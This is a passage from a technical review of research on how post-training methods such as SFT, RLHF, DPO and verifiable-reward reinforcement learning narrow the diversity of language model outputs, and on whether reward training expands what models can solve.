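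Soft preference learning, the method of Slocum and colleagues, changes the objective instead. The KL penalty combines two quantities: the cross-entropy $H(\pi,\pi_{\text{ref}})$, which is high when the policy writes text that the reference model finds unlikely, and the policy's own entropy $H(\pi)$, which the penalty rewards. Slocum and colleagues give each its own weight:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)]+\alpha H(\pi)-\beta H(\pi,\pi_{\text{ref}}),\qquad \pi^*(y)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\beta/\alpha}\,p(y)^{1/\alpha}$$

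This $\alpha$ is unrelated to typicality bias. At $\alpha=\beta$, the objective is the usual one. At $\alpha=1$, the exponent on the vote is 1, and an 80–20 split among raters stays 80–20 if the reference model is neutral. But the exponent on the reference model's probabilities also changes. With $\beta=0.1$ and $\alpha=1$, a text that the reference model considers a million times less likely than another becomes only four times less likely, so the model produces a good deal of bad writing. Slocum and colleagues found that intermediate values of $\alpha$ worked best.

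The ratio $\alpha/\beta$ acts as a kind of temperature on whole answers and keeps their order of probability, whereas ordinary temperature acts on each token and soon produces nonsense when raised. Soft preference learning gave a better trade-off than DPO at raised temperatures on all nine pairings of a quality measure with a variety measure, and on six of them it beat every other sampling method tested. It also helped on hard school mathematics problems, those that needed more than 64 attempts to solve. With 128 attempts, its accuracy was 10% higher than DPO's and 4% higher than that of DPO with a raised temperature. Plain DPO did best on easy and medium problems.

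Neither method fully removes the limitation that Christiano described, because each score or vote still applies to a single answer. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces DARLING, a method that makes the reward for each answer depend on the model's other answers to the same prompt. The model writes eight answers to each prompt, and a classifier trained on human annotations groups those that mean the same thing. The algorithm then multiplies each answer's quality score by the share of the other answers that differ from it. If six of eight jokes use the same pun, each of the six keeps 2/7 of its score, while a joke unlike all the others keeps its full score.

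The following results are for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with a reward model supplying the quality scores, as in RLHF. "Distinct answers" is the average number of different meanings among repeated answers to a prompt. The win rate measures quality as judged by a language model, corrected for length.

| Training | Distinct answers | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.28 | 31.9% |
| GRPO | 2.08 | 48.7% |
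| DivPO | 4.34 | 43.5% |
| DARLING | 5.49 | 55.2% |

GRPO raised quality but lost more than half the variety, and DARLING did better than GRPO on both. DARLING's result depends partly on omitting a step in GRPO, which normally divides the reward differences within a group by their standard deviation. That division inflates trivial gaps between nearly equal answers. When Li, Zhang and colleagues kept it, DARLING produced only 3.35 distinct answers. Removing it from plain GRPO raised the number only from 2.08 to 2.28, so DARLING's gain in variety comes from combining the variety reward with the change in scaling.

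In a separate test with verifiable rewards on competition mathematics, DARLING raised pass@1 by 3.5 points and pass@128 by 7.6 points over GRPO for a 4-billion-parameter model. For a 14-billion-parameter model, the gains were 1.9 and 10.2 points. Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) pursue the same aim in *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* with determinantal point processes, which give a set of answers a higher score the less alike the answers are.

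### Sameness that the measures miss

How well a reward for variety works depends on how variety is measured. When Li, Zhang and colleagues replaced the classifier with a count of unique four-word sequences, the number of distinct answers fell to 3.59. In mathematics, the model often earned this reward by switching to another language or writing about how hard the problem was.

The classifier also misses some kinds of similarity. When asked to name one shop that sells leather wallets, without giving its reasoning, Llama-3.3-70B answered "Amazon" all four times. After training with DARLING, it suggested Fossil, Coach and, twice, Bellroy. But all four new answers had the same structure. They gave the brand name and then a long list of its merits, even though the user had asked for no reasoning.

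*Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse*, a 2026 ICML workshop paper, reports this kind of problem in fiction. It examines two story features that word counts and embeddings capture poorly: the emotional arc and the type of opening. Both collapsed even in models trained with methods meant to preserve variety. The paper tentatively attributes this to implicit signals in the preferences, which the model exploits and training amplifies. For instance, if stories with hopeful endings score slightly higher, a model can vary its names, settings and vocabulary as much as the variety reward requires and still end every story hopefully.

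*Narrative Flattening* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives an idea of how much variety can disappear at this level, though it did not test any method for preserving it. OLMo 32B models continued stories from *The New Yorker*, writing workshops and a self-publishing site. Human continuations from the three sources differed clearly in style. After SFT, DPO and training with verifiable rewards, the differences in style between the model's continuations were more than 90% smaller. The model's stories also moved between topics at a more even pace and had neutral feeling in place of conflict and surprise. The loss was greatest for the *New Yorker* stories, whose human originals were furthest from the model's default style.

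## Which training stage removes variety

Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to copy examples, can make its outputs less varied if the examples come from a narrow source. RLHF can also reduce variety, by training the model to maximise a reward. Most chat models go through both stages, so researchers compare versions of the same model from before and after each one to find out which removes more variety. The widespread belief that RLHF is responsible grew out of observations made in 2022 of a model that OpenAI had not actually trained with RLHF.

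### The model that favoured 97

In *Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), the pseudonymous researcher Janus compared two OpenAI models: davinci, a base model, and text-davinci-002, which OpenAI had trained to follow instructions. When Janus asked for a random integer between 0 and 100, davinci spread its probability fairly evenly, with slightly more on 42. Text-davinci-002 put far more on 97 than on any other number. Rewording the request often changed the most likely number, usually to 33 or 42, but that number still had a probability of roughly 10% to 70%, compared with about 1% under an even spread. If the prompt said that the number came from a fair die, text-davinci-002 gave the highest number on the die the most probability. It came close to an even spread only when the prompt imitated a Python session.

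Longer answers had the same problem. text-davinci-002 repeatedly answered the question "Are bugs real?" by saying that there is no one answer, often with more than 99% of the probability on a single next token. Janus rewrote part of a reply and let the model continue from there, and after one substantial change the reply still ended with exactly the same sentence. A story about a lawyer hired by a Google chatbot kept ending early, with the narrator walking out. OpenAI's training examples probably included few such stories, so Janus doubted that the model had memorised the ending.

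In the original title, Janus blamed RLHF. Janus withdrew the claim later that month, after several sources said that OpenAI had trained the model in another way. OpenAI then published the details. According to Scale AI's *How Much Better is OpenAI's Newest GPT-3 Model?*, OpenAI had used SFT on human-written demonstrations and on model answers that labellers had given the top mark, 7 out of 7.

This did not fully clear reward training. According to Jan Leike, who then worked at OpenAI, the highly rated answers came from a mix of previously trained models, with few if any from base models. If some of these had been through RLHF, text-davinci-002 may have copied habits that RLHF had created. Keeping only top-rated answers is also a way of maximising ratings. If an earlier model gives answer $y$ with probability $\pi_{\text{old}}(y)$, and labellers give it the top mark with probability $s(y)$,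 the answers that pass the filter have the distribution

$$p(y)\propto\pi_{\text{old}}(y)\,s(y)$$

Suppose the earlier model gives a cautious answer 60% of the time and a playful one 40% of the time. If labellers give the top mark to half of the cautious answers and a quarter of the playful ones, 75% of the training examples will be cautious. The formula is the optimum of KL-penalised reward training with $s(y)$ in place of $\exp(r/\beta)$, so copying these answers perfectly has the same effect as a mild round of reward training. The case of text-davinci-002 therefore shows that a model can collapse without reinforcement learning, but not that unfiltered demonstrations would have had the same effect.

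### A comparison with an RLHF model

OpenAI's next model, text-davinci-003, was trained with RLHF, using PPO and a reward model. In March 2023 another post from Conjecture, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, tested it on Janus's prompts. The model did not show the preference for 97. Across four prompts for random numbers, the base model did not have consistently higher entropy than the two trained models. The lawyer story was also weaker evidence than it had seemed, because the continuations from the base model, davinci, were similar to one another too. The narrator or the chatbot's spokesman left in six of its first ten continuations, and three others got stuck repeating themselves, though some similarity was to be expected at a temperature of only 0.3.

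The post also argued on theoretical grounds that RLHF should cause less collapse, because the KL penalty keeps a policy near its reference model, while ordinary SFT has no such restraint. This argument is weak, since the penalty is small even when the policy loses a whole peak of the reference model's distribution. The post conceded that the constants in its entropy bound might be too large for the bound to matter.

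Commenters raised two objections to the measurements. One was that the first version of the post used davinci as the base model, when OpenAI had built both later models on code-davinci-002. The post had found a prompt on which davinci had by far the lowest entropy, but no case was as stark once code-davinci-002 was included. The correction affects Janus's result less, because code-davinci-002 usually distributed its random numbers much as davinci did.

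The more serious objection was to measuring variety by next-token entropy. A model can have many reasonable next words at every step and still end every story the same way. The commenter's example was an over-optimised OpenAI model whose stories all ended at wedding parties. Its entropy at each token might look normal, because many different stories can end with a wedding. The same commenter had spent hours generating poems and found those by text-davinci-003 "hopelessly Hallmarkesque", while text-davinci-002 changed topic and form easily. This is one user's impression, but it reverses the two models' order in the random-number test. The post's author had tried comparing whole answers by their embeddings, but gave up when similar answers had embeddings that were far apart.

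Comparing text-davinci-002 with text-davinci-003 could not have shown which training stage removes variety, even with a perfect measure of variety. OpenAI did not release the training data, and text-davinci-003 had gone through SFT before PPO, possibly including the kind of SFT used for text-davinci-002. A difference between the two models could therefore come from the method, the examples or the order of training.

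### The first controlled test

Kirk and colleagues removed most of this uncertainty by training the models themselves. They fine-tuned the base model LLaMA 7B on about 120,000 Reddit posts with summaries. They then trained a reward model on about 64,000 human comparisons of summaries, and used PPO to train the SFT model against it at $\beta=0.05$. The SFT and RLHF versions differ only by this last step, so it must have caused the drop in per-input diversity, which they measured with distinct n-grams and embeddings. The pattern was the same in a second model family, OPT, at sizes from 125 million to 6.7 billion parameters.

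Across-input diversity fell too, though by much less. To see whether the reward model alone was responsible, the researchers tried best-of-16 sampling, in which the SFT model writes 16 summaries and the reward model picks one, with no further training. By the same two measures, the summaries chosen for different posts were at least about as varied as ordinary SFT summaries. The reward model's preferences therefore cannot fully explain the RLHF model's drop in across-input diversity, some of which came from the reinforcement learning.

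The experiment leaves out the base model, so it cannot show which stage removes more variety. RLHF reduced the variety that remained after SFT, but SFT may already have removed a larger amount than RLHF, a smaller amount, or none.

In the instruction-following test, Kirk and colleagues found no meaningful difference in variety, but the SFT model had learned to copy an RLHF model. They used existing models from a project called AlpacaFarm, whose SFT examples were answers by text-davinci-003, which had itself been trained with RLHF. Those answers may already have varied so little that RLHF had little variety left to remove.

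With GPT-4 as the judge, the RLHF models beat the SFT models in both tasks, on familiar and unfamiliar inputs. For summaries, the familiar inputs were Reddit posts and the unfamiliar ones were news articles from CNN and the *Daily Mail*. Best-of-16 sampling did better still, and all three methods lost about the same amount of quality on news. The reward model worked well on both, picking the human-preferred summary 75.8% of the time on Reddit posts and 71.6% on news. For instructions, RLHF came first on every test set. Its quality fell about as much as SFT's on AlpacaEval, a collection of instructions from other data sets, but much less on requests with several connected steps. RLHF's quality therefore held up better than SFT's mainly when the inputs changed a lot.

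Kirk and colleagues trained summarisation models with KL penalties ($\beta$) of 0.01, 0.05, 0.5 and 1.0. A higher penalty, which keeps the model closer to the SFT model, generally made the summaries worse, as they had expected, but it also made them less varied. If variety were lost simply because the model moved away from the SFT model, a higher penalty should have reduced the loss.

The formula for the optimal policy predicts the reverse. At $\beta=1.0$, a one-point lead in reward multiplies the odds of an answer by only 2.7. Unless the reward gaps were very large, the optimal policy would have stayed close to the SFT model and kept most of its variety. The most likely explanation is that PPO did not reach the optimum and that some of the narrowing came from the training process, not the objective. Kirk and colleagues did not identify the cause.

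### Measurements that start from the base model

*Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, by O'Mahony and colleagues (2024), followed models through each step of a typical pipeline in a controlled set-up. It measures variety in a model's next-token predictions separately from variety in the texts it generates, and reports that SFT and reward-based training affect the two differently. This supports the objection about wedding parties, that a study of token entropy and a study comparing finished texts can disagree about the same model. Karouzos and colleagues cite the work as attributing the collapse in creative tasks to the reward step.

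Studies of reasoning suggest that SFT removes variety. *Assessing Diversity Collapse in Reasoning*, by Dang, Baek and colleagues (2025), found that pass@k deteriorates during SFT and does not recover with reinforcement learning. The paper attributes the decline to the model concentrating probability on one line of reasoning and one final answer for each question.

*Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) tested RLHF more directly, using a public pipeline with separate model versions after SFT, DPO and PPO. It measured the branching factor, roughly the number of next tokens the model is effectively choosing among. On story generation, SFT caused the largest drop. DPO then lowered the factor from 2.35 to 2.17, and PPO lowered it from 2.35 to 2.19. Iterative DPO, which repeats DPO in rounds, kept some of the breadth.

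The effect of a fall from 2.35 to 2.19 compounds with every token. Over 200 tokens, a model with 2.35 effective choices per token has $2.35^{200}$ effective texts, more than a million times as many as a model with 2.19. Most of these texts would differ only in wording, so this factor is a poor measure of how many different stories were lost. But the compounding explains why a modest change in a token-level measure can go with a large change in whole answers.

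Two other studies from 2026 used verifiable rewards in the last stage. One of them, *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, reports that answers to open-ended questions are already strikingly similar after SFT, before DPO or reinforcement learning, and suggests that the similarity may come from the base model. The base model must be measured to tell whether the similarity began there or during SFT.

*I've Seen How This Goes* (2026) measures variety across the training stages of OLMo-2-7B. Its measure is based on how surprising each new answer is, given the earlier answers to the same prompt. Variety fell at every step, from base model to SFT, to DPO, to training with verifiable rewards. The three comparisons were preregistered, and all were statistically significant on two sets of prompts. For one of these sets, the answers were also matched for length, which addresses one of the concerns Kirk and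 colleagues had about their own measures.

### Three routes from one base model

A pipeline always runs its stages on particular data and in a particular order. Karouzos and colleagues therefore compared three routes from the same starting point, the 7-billion-parameter base model of OLMo 3, whose developers have published versions from every stage. With the base model itself, this gave 13 models:

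- Think (three models) learns to write out its reasoning before it answers. Its SFT data are about 2.3 million examples written by two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. DPO and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards follow.
- Instruct (three models) answers directly. Its SFT stage starts from the Think SFT model and adds about 2.2 million examples from a wider range of sources, with the reasoning removed. DPO and the same kind of reinforcement learning follow.
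- RL-Zero (six models) skips SFT and DPO. The developers applied reinforcement learning directly to the base model, with different versions for mathematics, code, instruction following and general tasks.

The researchers sampled 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks, including summaries, stories, programming, mathematics and contested questions of value. They used a temperature of 0.6 throughout and removed the written reasoning before comparing answers. The table gives the change in average embedding distance at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's.

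| Route | SFT | DPO | Verifiable rewards | Variety kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

Instruct's SFT stage started from the Think SFT model, which had already lost 62%, rather than from the base model. The second round of SFT brought back 24 points, which left Instruct at −38. SFT can therefore also increase a model's variety if its examples are more varied than what the model currently produces. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the recovery to the larger number of sources, which fits the expectation that a model with few teachers will have little variety. They note that retraining a collapsed model may have effects of its own. Nobody trained an Instruct model from the base model on the same data, so the loss that these data alone would cause is unknown.

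DPO lowered Instruct's variety score by 23 points and Think's by only 4. Both DPO datasets used the same pool of prompts, though Instruct's also included multi-turn conversations and pairs judged by GPT models. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference mostly to how much variety each model still had after SFT. If SFT has left a model with a narrow range of answers, the preferred and rejected answers are both close to what it usually says, so DPO has little contrast to learn from.

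The averages hide large differences between tasks. The next table follows the Instruct route on three of them, again by embedding distance.

| Task | Base | After SFT | After DPO | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries (CNN/DailyMail) | 0.279 | 0.223 | 0.075 | 0.072 |
| Stories (WritingPrompts) | 0.540 | 0.276 | 0.225 | 0.202 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 0.172 | 0.105 | 0.141 | 0.078 |

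Most of the loss of variety came at DPO for news summaries and at SFT for stories. In mathematics, DPO restored some variety, but the reinforcement learning that followed removed more than DPO had restored. DPO also greatly improved the quality of the news summaries. A language model judge preferred the SFT model's summaries to the reference summaries 20.0% of the time, and the DPO model's 95.4% of the time.

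Think gained a little variety in its last training stage, mostly in summaries and code. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning without a KL penalty let the model produce kinds of answer again that earlier stages had suppressed. Instruct lost variety in the same kind of training, also without the penalty, so the missing penalty cannot be the whole explanation.

RL-Zero kept 93% of the base model's variety, but this is weak evidence that reward training is harmless on its own, because most of these models had changed little. They solved between 49.8% and 61.0% of the GSM8K problems at the first attempt, compared with 56.0% for the base model and 93% for the final Think model. Their stories beat the base model's about half the time, which is no better than chance. Training that hardly improves a model's stories is unlikely to make it stop producing some of them. The type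 of reward made some difference. The version trained to follow instructions kept 99% of the base model's variety, and the one trained on code kept 88%.

The result here also depends on the measure. On stories, the Think route raised the distinct n-gram score from 0.23 to 0.80, while embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that trained models use varied words for the same content. Some of the rise in the n-gram score may occur because base models often get stuck repeating sentences at low temperatures, which lowers their score.

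To check whether written reasoning narrows the answers, the researchers made the Think models skip it. Most tasks did not regain their variety. The researchers report that none did, but their figures for summaries do not support this. On Reddit posts, the final Think model's embedding distance rose from 0.161 to 0.323 without reasoning, close to the base model's 0.353. Its win rate against reference summaries fell from 38.2% to 12.5%, so much of the regained variety may come from bad summaries.

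### Lost errors and lost correct answers

A model that makes fewer mistakes will usually look less varied, because there are many ways to be wrong. If a model answers a sum sixteen times, it might give eight correct answers and eight different wrong ones. Perfect training would make all sixteen answers the same, but the only variety lost would be errors.

On six tasks with automatic checks, Karouzos and colleagues separated this harmless loss from the rest. For prompts with at least two correct answers, they computed the average embedding distance over all sixteen answers ($D_a$) and over only the correct ones ($D_c$). If training had only removed errors, $D_a$ would have fallen and $D_c$ would have stayed the same. The fall in $D_c$ divided by the fall in $D_a$ therefore roughly estimates the share of the loss that is real narrowing. The table gives this share for the final Instruct model,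 calculated from their results.

| Task | All answers, base to final | Correct answers, base to final | Share of the loss that is narrowing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkable instructions (IFEval) | 0.349 to 0.154 | 0.333 to 0.155 | 91% |
| Algebra (MATH) | 0.146 to 0.057 | 0.119 to 0.057 | 70% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 0.172 to 0.078 | 0.135 to 0.074 | 65% |
| Short programs (MBPP) | 0.291 to 0.069 | 0.196 to 0.058 | 62% |
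| Geometry (MATH) | 0.198 to 0.101 | 0.145 to 0.087 | 60% |
| Programs (HumanEval) | 0.411 to 0.093 | 0.123 to 0.091 | 10% |

Karouzos and colleagues state somewhat lower shares for IFEval and mathematics. For MBPP they give 38%, which does not match their detailed results for either final model and may be the share due to lost errors.

HumanEval is the clearest case of harmless loss, but the comparison rests on few problems. Even with sixteen attempts, the base model solved only 14% of the set, so its figure for correct answers covers at most that share, presumably the easiest problems. The final Instruct model solved 98.2%, so the two figures describe largely different problems. A comparison of program structure still gives the finding some support. On a scale from 0 to 1, correct HumanEval programs differed from one another by 0.590 for the base model and 0.593 for Instruct. On MBPP, where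 both models solved about half the problems, the difference between correct programs fell from 0.927 to 0.693.

Narrowing among correct answers matters in practice even when a question has only one right answer. A common way to improve accuracy is to sample several solutions and take a majority vote, which helps if different solutions fail in different ways. On GSM8K, voting over sixteen samples raised the base model's accuracy by 24 points and Think's by 0.4, but this is weak evidence because Think had little room for improvement. An RL-Zero model and the Think model without reasoning make a fairer comparison, since each solved about 49% of the algebra problems at the first attempt. The RL-Zero model, which had twice the variety among its correct answers, gained 15 points from voting, while the Think model gained 7.

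### Why the studies disagree

The table sets out the studies that locate the loss at a particular stage.

| Study | Measured from | Later training | Measure | Main loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kirk and colleagues | SFT model | PPO on human preferences | n-grams, embeddings | RLHF |
| *Assessing Diversity Collapse in Reasoning* | start of SFT | reinforcement learning | pass@k | SFT |
| *Beyond Surface Alignment* | base model | DPO or PPO | branching factor | SFT |
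| *I've Seen How This Goes* | base model | DPO, verifiable rewards | surprise of further answers | every stage |
| Karouzos and colleagues, Think | base model | DPO, verifiable rewards | embeddings | SFT |
| Karouzos and colleagues, Instruct | Think SFT model, compared with base | DPO, verifiable rewards | embeddings | SFT, then DPO |

Much of the disagreement comes from where each study starts measuring. Kirk and colleagues could not have found that SFT was the main cause, because they did not measure the model before SFT. Studies that start with the base model have the opposite bias, because the first stage has the most variety to remove. If SFT halves a model's variety and reward training halves what remains, SFT accounts for a loss of 50 percentage points and reward training for 25, although each had the same proportional effect. The Instruct route is close to this case. SFT removed 38%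 of the base model's variety, and DPO removed another 23 percentage points, which was 37% of the variety left after SFT.

The training data for a given stage also differ between studies. In SFT, a model may learn to copy thousands of Reddit users, as in Kirk and colleagues' summaries, or two reasoning models, as in Think. The human summaries probably left a good deal of variety for RLHF to remove, whereas the two reasoning models left little for later stages to remove. For this reason, Karouzos and colleagues argue that the data determine the stage at which the collapse happens. Their three routes are consistent with this, but the routes also differ in starting point and answer format, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the data.

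The methods grouped under "reward" differ just as much. Only Kirk and colleagues and *Beyond Surface Alignment* tested PPO with a reward model, which is what RLHF usually means. The OLMo studies used DPO and then verifiable rewards, so the −5 for Instruct is not an estimate of RLHF's effect.

Different measures can give opposite results even on the same task. Kirk and colleagues found that distinct n-grams and embedding distance both fell after RLHF in summaries of Reddit posts. Karouzos and colleagues also tested summaries of Reddit posts, but found that DPO lowered Instruct's embedding distance from 0.268 to 0.202 while slightly raising its n-gram score, from 0.69 to 0.71. Neither measure would detect the collapse in emotional arcs and story openings that *Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse* found in fiction. The two summary studies also used different sampling temperatures, 1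 for Kirk and colleagues and 0.6 for Karouzos and colleagues. The 0.6 setting lowered the base model's embedding distance by 11% on average compared with its recommended settings, which made the later losses of variety look slightly smaller.

None of these studies has a design that allows a general ranking of SFT and RLHF, so the evidence only supports conclusions about particular pipelines. SFT caused most of the loss of variety in Think, and RLHF removed a large part of the variety that remained after SFT in Kirk and colleagues' summaries. An experiment to rank the two methods would train one base model on demonstrations from many writers and, separately, from a few. It would then apply the same RLHF to both versions and to the base model, and count the distinct acceptable answers after every stage.

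## Whether reward training finds new behaviour

Research on reward training uses "exploration" in two senses. It can mean that a model tries varied answers during training, which gives the algorithm something to choose between. It can also mean that the finished model can give good answers that were out of reach at the start. Exploration in the first sense does not guarantee it in the second. In *The Invisible Leash*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) sampled 32 answers to each of a set of mathematics questions from several models before and after training with verifiable rewards. For one model, ProRL, token entropy rose from 0.44 to 0.52, meaning that its wording became less predictable, but the entropy of its final answers fell from 1.30 to 0.66, meaning that those answers became less varied. Some of that fall reflects fewer errors, since accuracy rose from 54.5% to 65.4%.

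With a checker, researchers can measure exploration in the second sense by comparing pass@k before and after training. Most of the evidence is therefore about verifiable rewards rather than human feedback.

### One update, step by step

Most of the algorithms in this research resemble GRPO. For each prompt, GRPO samples a group of answers from the current model and scores them. An answer's advantage is its score minus the group's average. The update makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely.

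Dang, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models*, analyse this update in a simplified policy that picks one of a few whole answers. Let $p_i$ be the probability of answer $i$, $I_g$ the answer drawn in sample $g$, $A_g$ its advantage, $G$ the group size and $\eta$ the step size. The logit of answer $i$ then changes by

$$\Delta\theta_i=\frac{\eta}{G}\sum_{g}A_g\big(\mathbf 1[I_g=i]-p_i\big)=\frac{\eta}{G}\sum_{g:\,I_g=i}A_g$$

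The two sums are equal because the advantages in a group add up to zero. If answer $i$ does not occur in the group, the right-hand sum is empty and the logit of $i$ does not change.

For example, a model might give a familiar correct solution 30% of the time, an unusual correct solution 0.01% of the time, and otherwise a wrong answer. A typical group of 16 contains five familiar solutions and eleven wrong answers. The average score is 0.31, so each correct answer has an advantage of 0.69 and each wrong one −0.31. At $\eta=1$, the familiar solution's probability rises to 40%. The unusual solution's rises from 0.0100% to 0.0107%, only because the wrong answer has become less likely. Later, when the familiar solution has reached 90%, a group of fourteen correct answers and two wrong ones would lower the unusual solution's probability from 0.0100% to 0.0091%.

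A model might solve a harder problem, one with no familiar solution, only once in 10,000 tries. The chance that the 16 samples from one visit to the problem include a success is then $1-0.9999^{16}$, or 0.16%. Otherwise, every answer scores 0, every advantage is 0, and the model learns nothing from the problem. The first success takes 625 visits on average, and a run that visits each problem 20 times has a 3% chance of seeing one. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that the problems that most need new reasoning provide no signal.

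This argument shows only that training cannot directly reinforce an answer the model never samples. A real model might still acquire such an answer indirectly, because it produces all its answers from the same parameters, and training on one problem can change its solutions to another.

### Base models that catch up

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) provides the best-known evidence against new behaviour. It compares open models before and after training with verifiable rewards. The mathematics tests used Qwen2.5 at 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Llama 3.1 at 8 billion, while the programming and image tests used other Qwen models. Most mathematics benchmarks used 128 samples per problem, and the hardest used 1,024. The trained models solved more problems with one sample each, but the base models caught up and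 usually moved ahead with tens or hundreds of samples. On Minerva, a set of quantitative science questions, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points with 128 samples per problem.

Yue and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves with GRPO, on 2,000 competition problems from Omni-MATH, and tested it on 821 others.

| Training steps | Pass@1, training problems | Pass@256, training problems | Pass@1, new problems | Pass@256, new problems |
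|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

The first 150 training steps brought most of the improvement on new problems and reduced coverage only slightly. The next 300 steps raised the score with one try by 3.2 points but lowered coverage with 256 tries by 4.4 points.

On AIME 2024, a competition paper with 30 problems, the base model solved 23 at least once. A trained version solved 19, all of them among the 23. In a sample of programming problems, the starting model solved 23 and the trained model 20, only one of which the starting model had not solved. But three of the six algorithms that Yue and colleagues compared ended slightly above the base model at $k=256$ on the new Omni-MATH problems. The declines were clearest after longer training.

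A base model with hundreds of tries can be right by luck, which may inflate base models' lead on AIME. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) therefore counts a success only if both the reasoning and the answer are correct, and finds that reward training then helps at every $k$. Yue and colleagues had already checked for luck by reading the solutions to the 25 hardest GSM8K problems that the base model had solved, and found at least one valid solution for 24 of them. They also saw the same lead in programming, where luck can't explain it because a guess is very unlikely to pass all the tests.

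*A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) found no consistent loss in reward-trained models at $k=5$ and $k=10$. This is compatible with Yue and colleagues' curves, which mostly cross at larger $k$. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) looked at individual problems instead of averages. It took 29 school problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got wrong before training, when it always chose the most likely token, and got right after training. The untrained model solved each within 64 samples.

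### Longer training

The main counterexample is ProRL, published by a team at NVIDIA in 2025. ProRL argues that the base model's advantage appears in areas such as mathematics, where pretraining had already covered the material, and that prolonged training widens the model's range elsewhere. According to *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), the expansion appeared on puzzles with letters arranged in two dimensions, which the starting model solved poorly. The starting model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, had already learned through SFT to imitate a stronger reasoning model. The second version of ProRL used 3,000 steps of reward training, several times as many as Yue and colleagues' run.

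Wu and colleagues, four of whom had also worked on ProRL, tested it question by question. They drew 4,096 or 8,192 samples per mathematics question and between 1,024 and 16,384 on other tasks. The table shows the results for the second version.

| Questions | Solved before and after | Gained | Lost | Never solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 1,349 | 9 | 62 | 127 |
| Other tasks | 1,039 | 39 | 113 | 666 |

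Some of the changes are due to chance, since a model can solve a rarely solved question in one set of samples and miss it in the next. But if training had changed nothing, chance would have produced about as many gains as losses. There were 175 losses and 48 gains, which is good evidence that the overall range shrank.

The claim that reward training expands what a model can do holds for some tasks. On three kinds of puzzle, including one form of graph colouring, the first version of ProRL stayed ahead of its starting model up to the largest number of tries tested. On a harder form of graph colouring, ProRL answered 96% of questions on the first try, compared with 12% for the starting model, but both reached 100% with 2,048 tries. On counting animals' legs, ProRL scored 28% with one try, compared with 4% for the starting model, but with 1,024 tries it scored 30%, compared with 40%.

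*BroRL* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) continued training the second version from the point where its progress had stalled, but increased the number of samples per prompt from 16 to 512. For a problem the model solves once in 10,000 tries, this raises the chance of at least one correct answer each time it comes up in training from 0.16% to 5%. The method learns only from groups that contain both right and wrong answers, and the share of samples in such groups rose from 41% to 62%. The mathematics score rose from 61.7 to 63.0, compared with 62.0 after further training with 16 samples. The gains are small, and they don't settle the dispute over coverage, because a higher score on a few tries can come entirely from problems that the model already solved sometimes.

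### Problems gained and lost

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, followed individual problems through training, which separates gains from losses. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 20 passes through about 7,500 problems, with eight samples per problem in each pass. Some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable, mostly early in training. A larger number of solvable problems became unsolvable, so the total number of solvable problems fell. On two harder benchmarks, the last 15 passes raised average pass@1 from 37.3% to 37.7% and lowered pass@256 from 75.2% to 70.6%.

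Some of the gains on "unsolvable" problems will be on ones the model could already solve occasionally, since a problem with a success rate of 1 in 200 has a 28% chance of going unsolved in 256 tries. A second experiment, by Chen, Zheng and colleagues, gives stronger support. It updated the model only on problems where all eight samples were wrong, and pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. GRPO subtracts the group's average score, so these groups would have had no effect under it. This experiment scored each wrong answer −1 and did not subtract the average, so every update made the sampled mistakes less likely. The probability they lost went to other answers, including correct ones that the model had not sampled.

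They attribute the losses to most updates going to problems that no longer need them. If one of eight samples is correct, the estimated success rate is 1/8, and pass@256 is already almost exactly 1. Further training on that problem can't add coverage, but it still concentrates the policy. Their method focuses updates on problems with few or no successes. On AIME 2025, it solved 19 of 30 problems within 256 tries, compared with 16 for the base model and 14 for GRPO. On the other three benchmarks, it roughly matched the base model at 256 tries, while ordinary training fell short of the base model. Its accuracy at one try was usually somewhat lower than GRPO's.

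*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) likewise finds that the losses occur on problems the base model solves only occasionally. It tested one model family on two mathematics benchmarks.

The pattern extends to tasks in which a model uses tools over many steps. *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (Oh, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) compared 14 base models with their released post-trained versions. On WebShop, a simulated online store, the 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 base model completed 88% of the tasks at least once in 128 tries, while the post-trained version completed 56%. The post-trained version completed 26% of the tasks on every try, and the base model completed none that consistently. Developers do not fully disclose how they train such models, and may mix SFT, preference training and training with verifiable rewards. The base models also had a simpler interface for calling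 tools. The differences therefore cannot be attributed to reinforcement learning alone.

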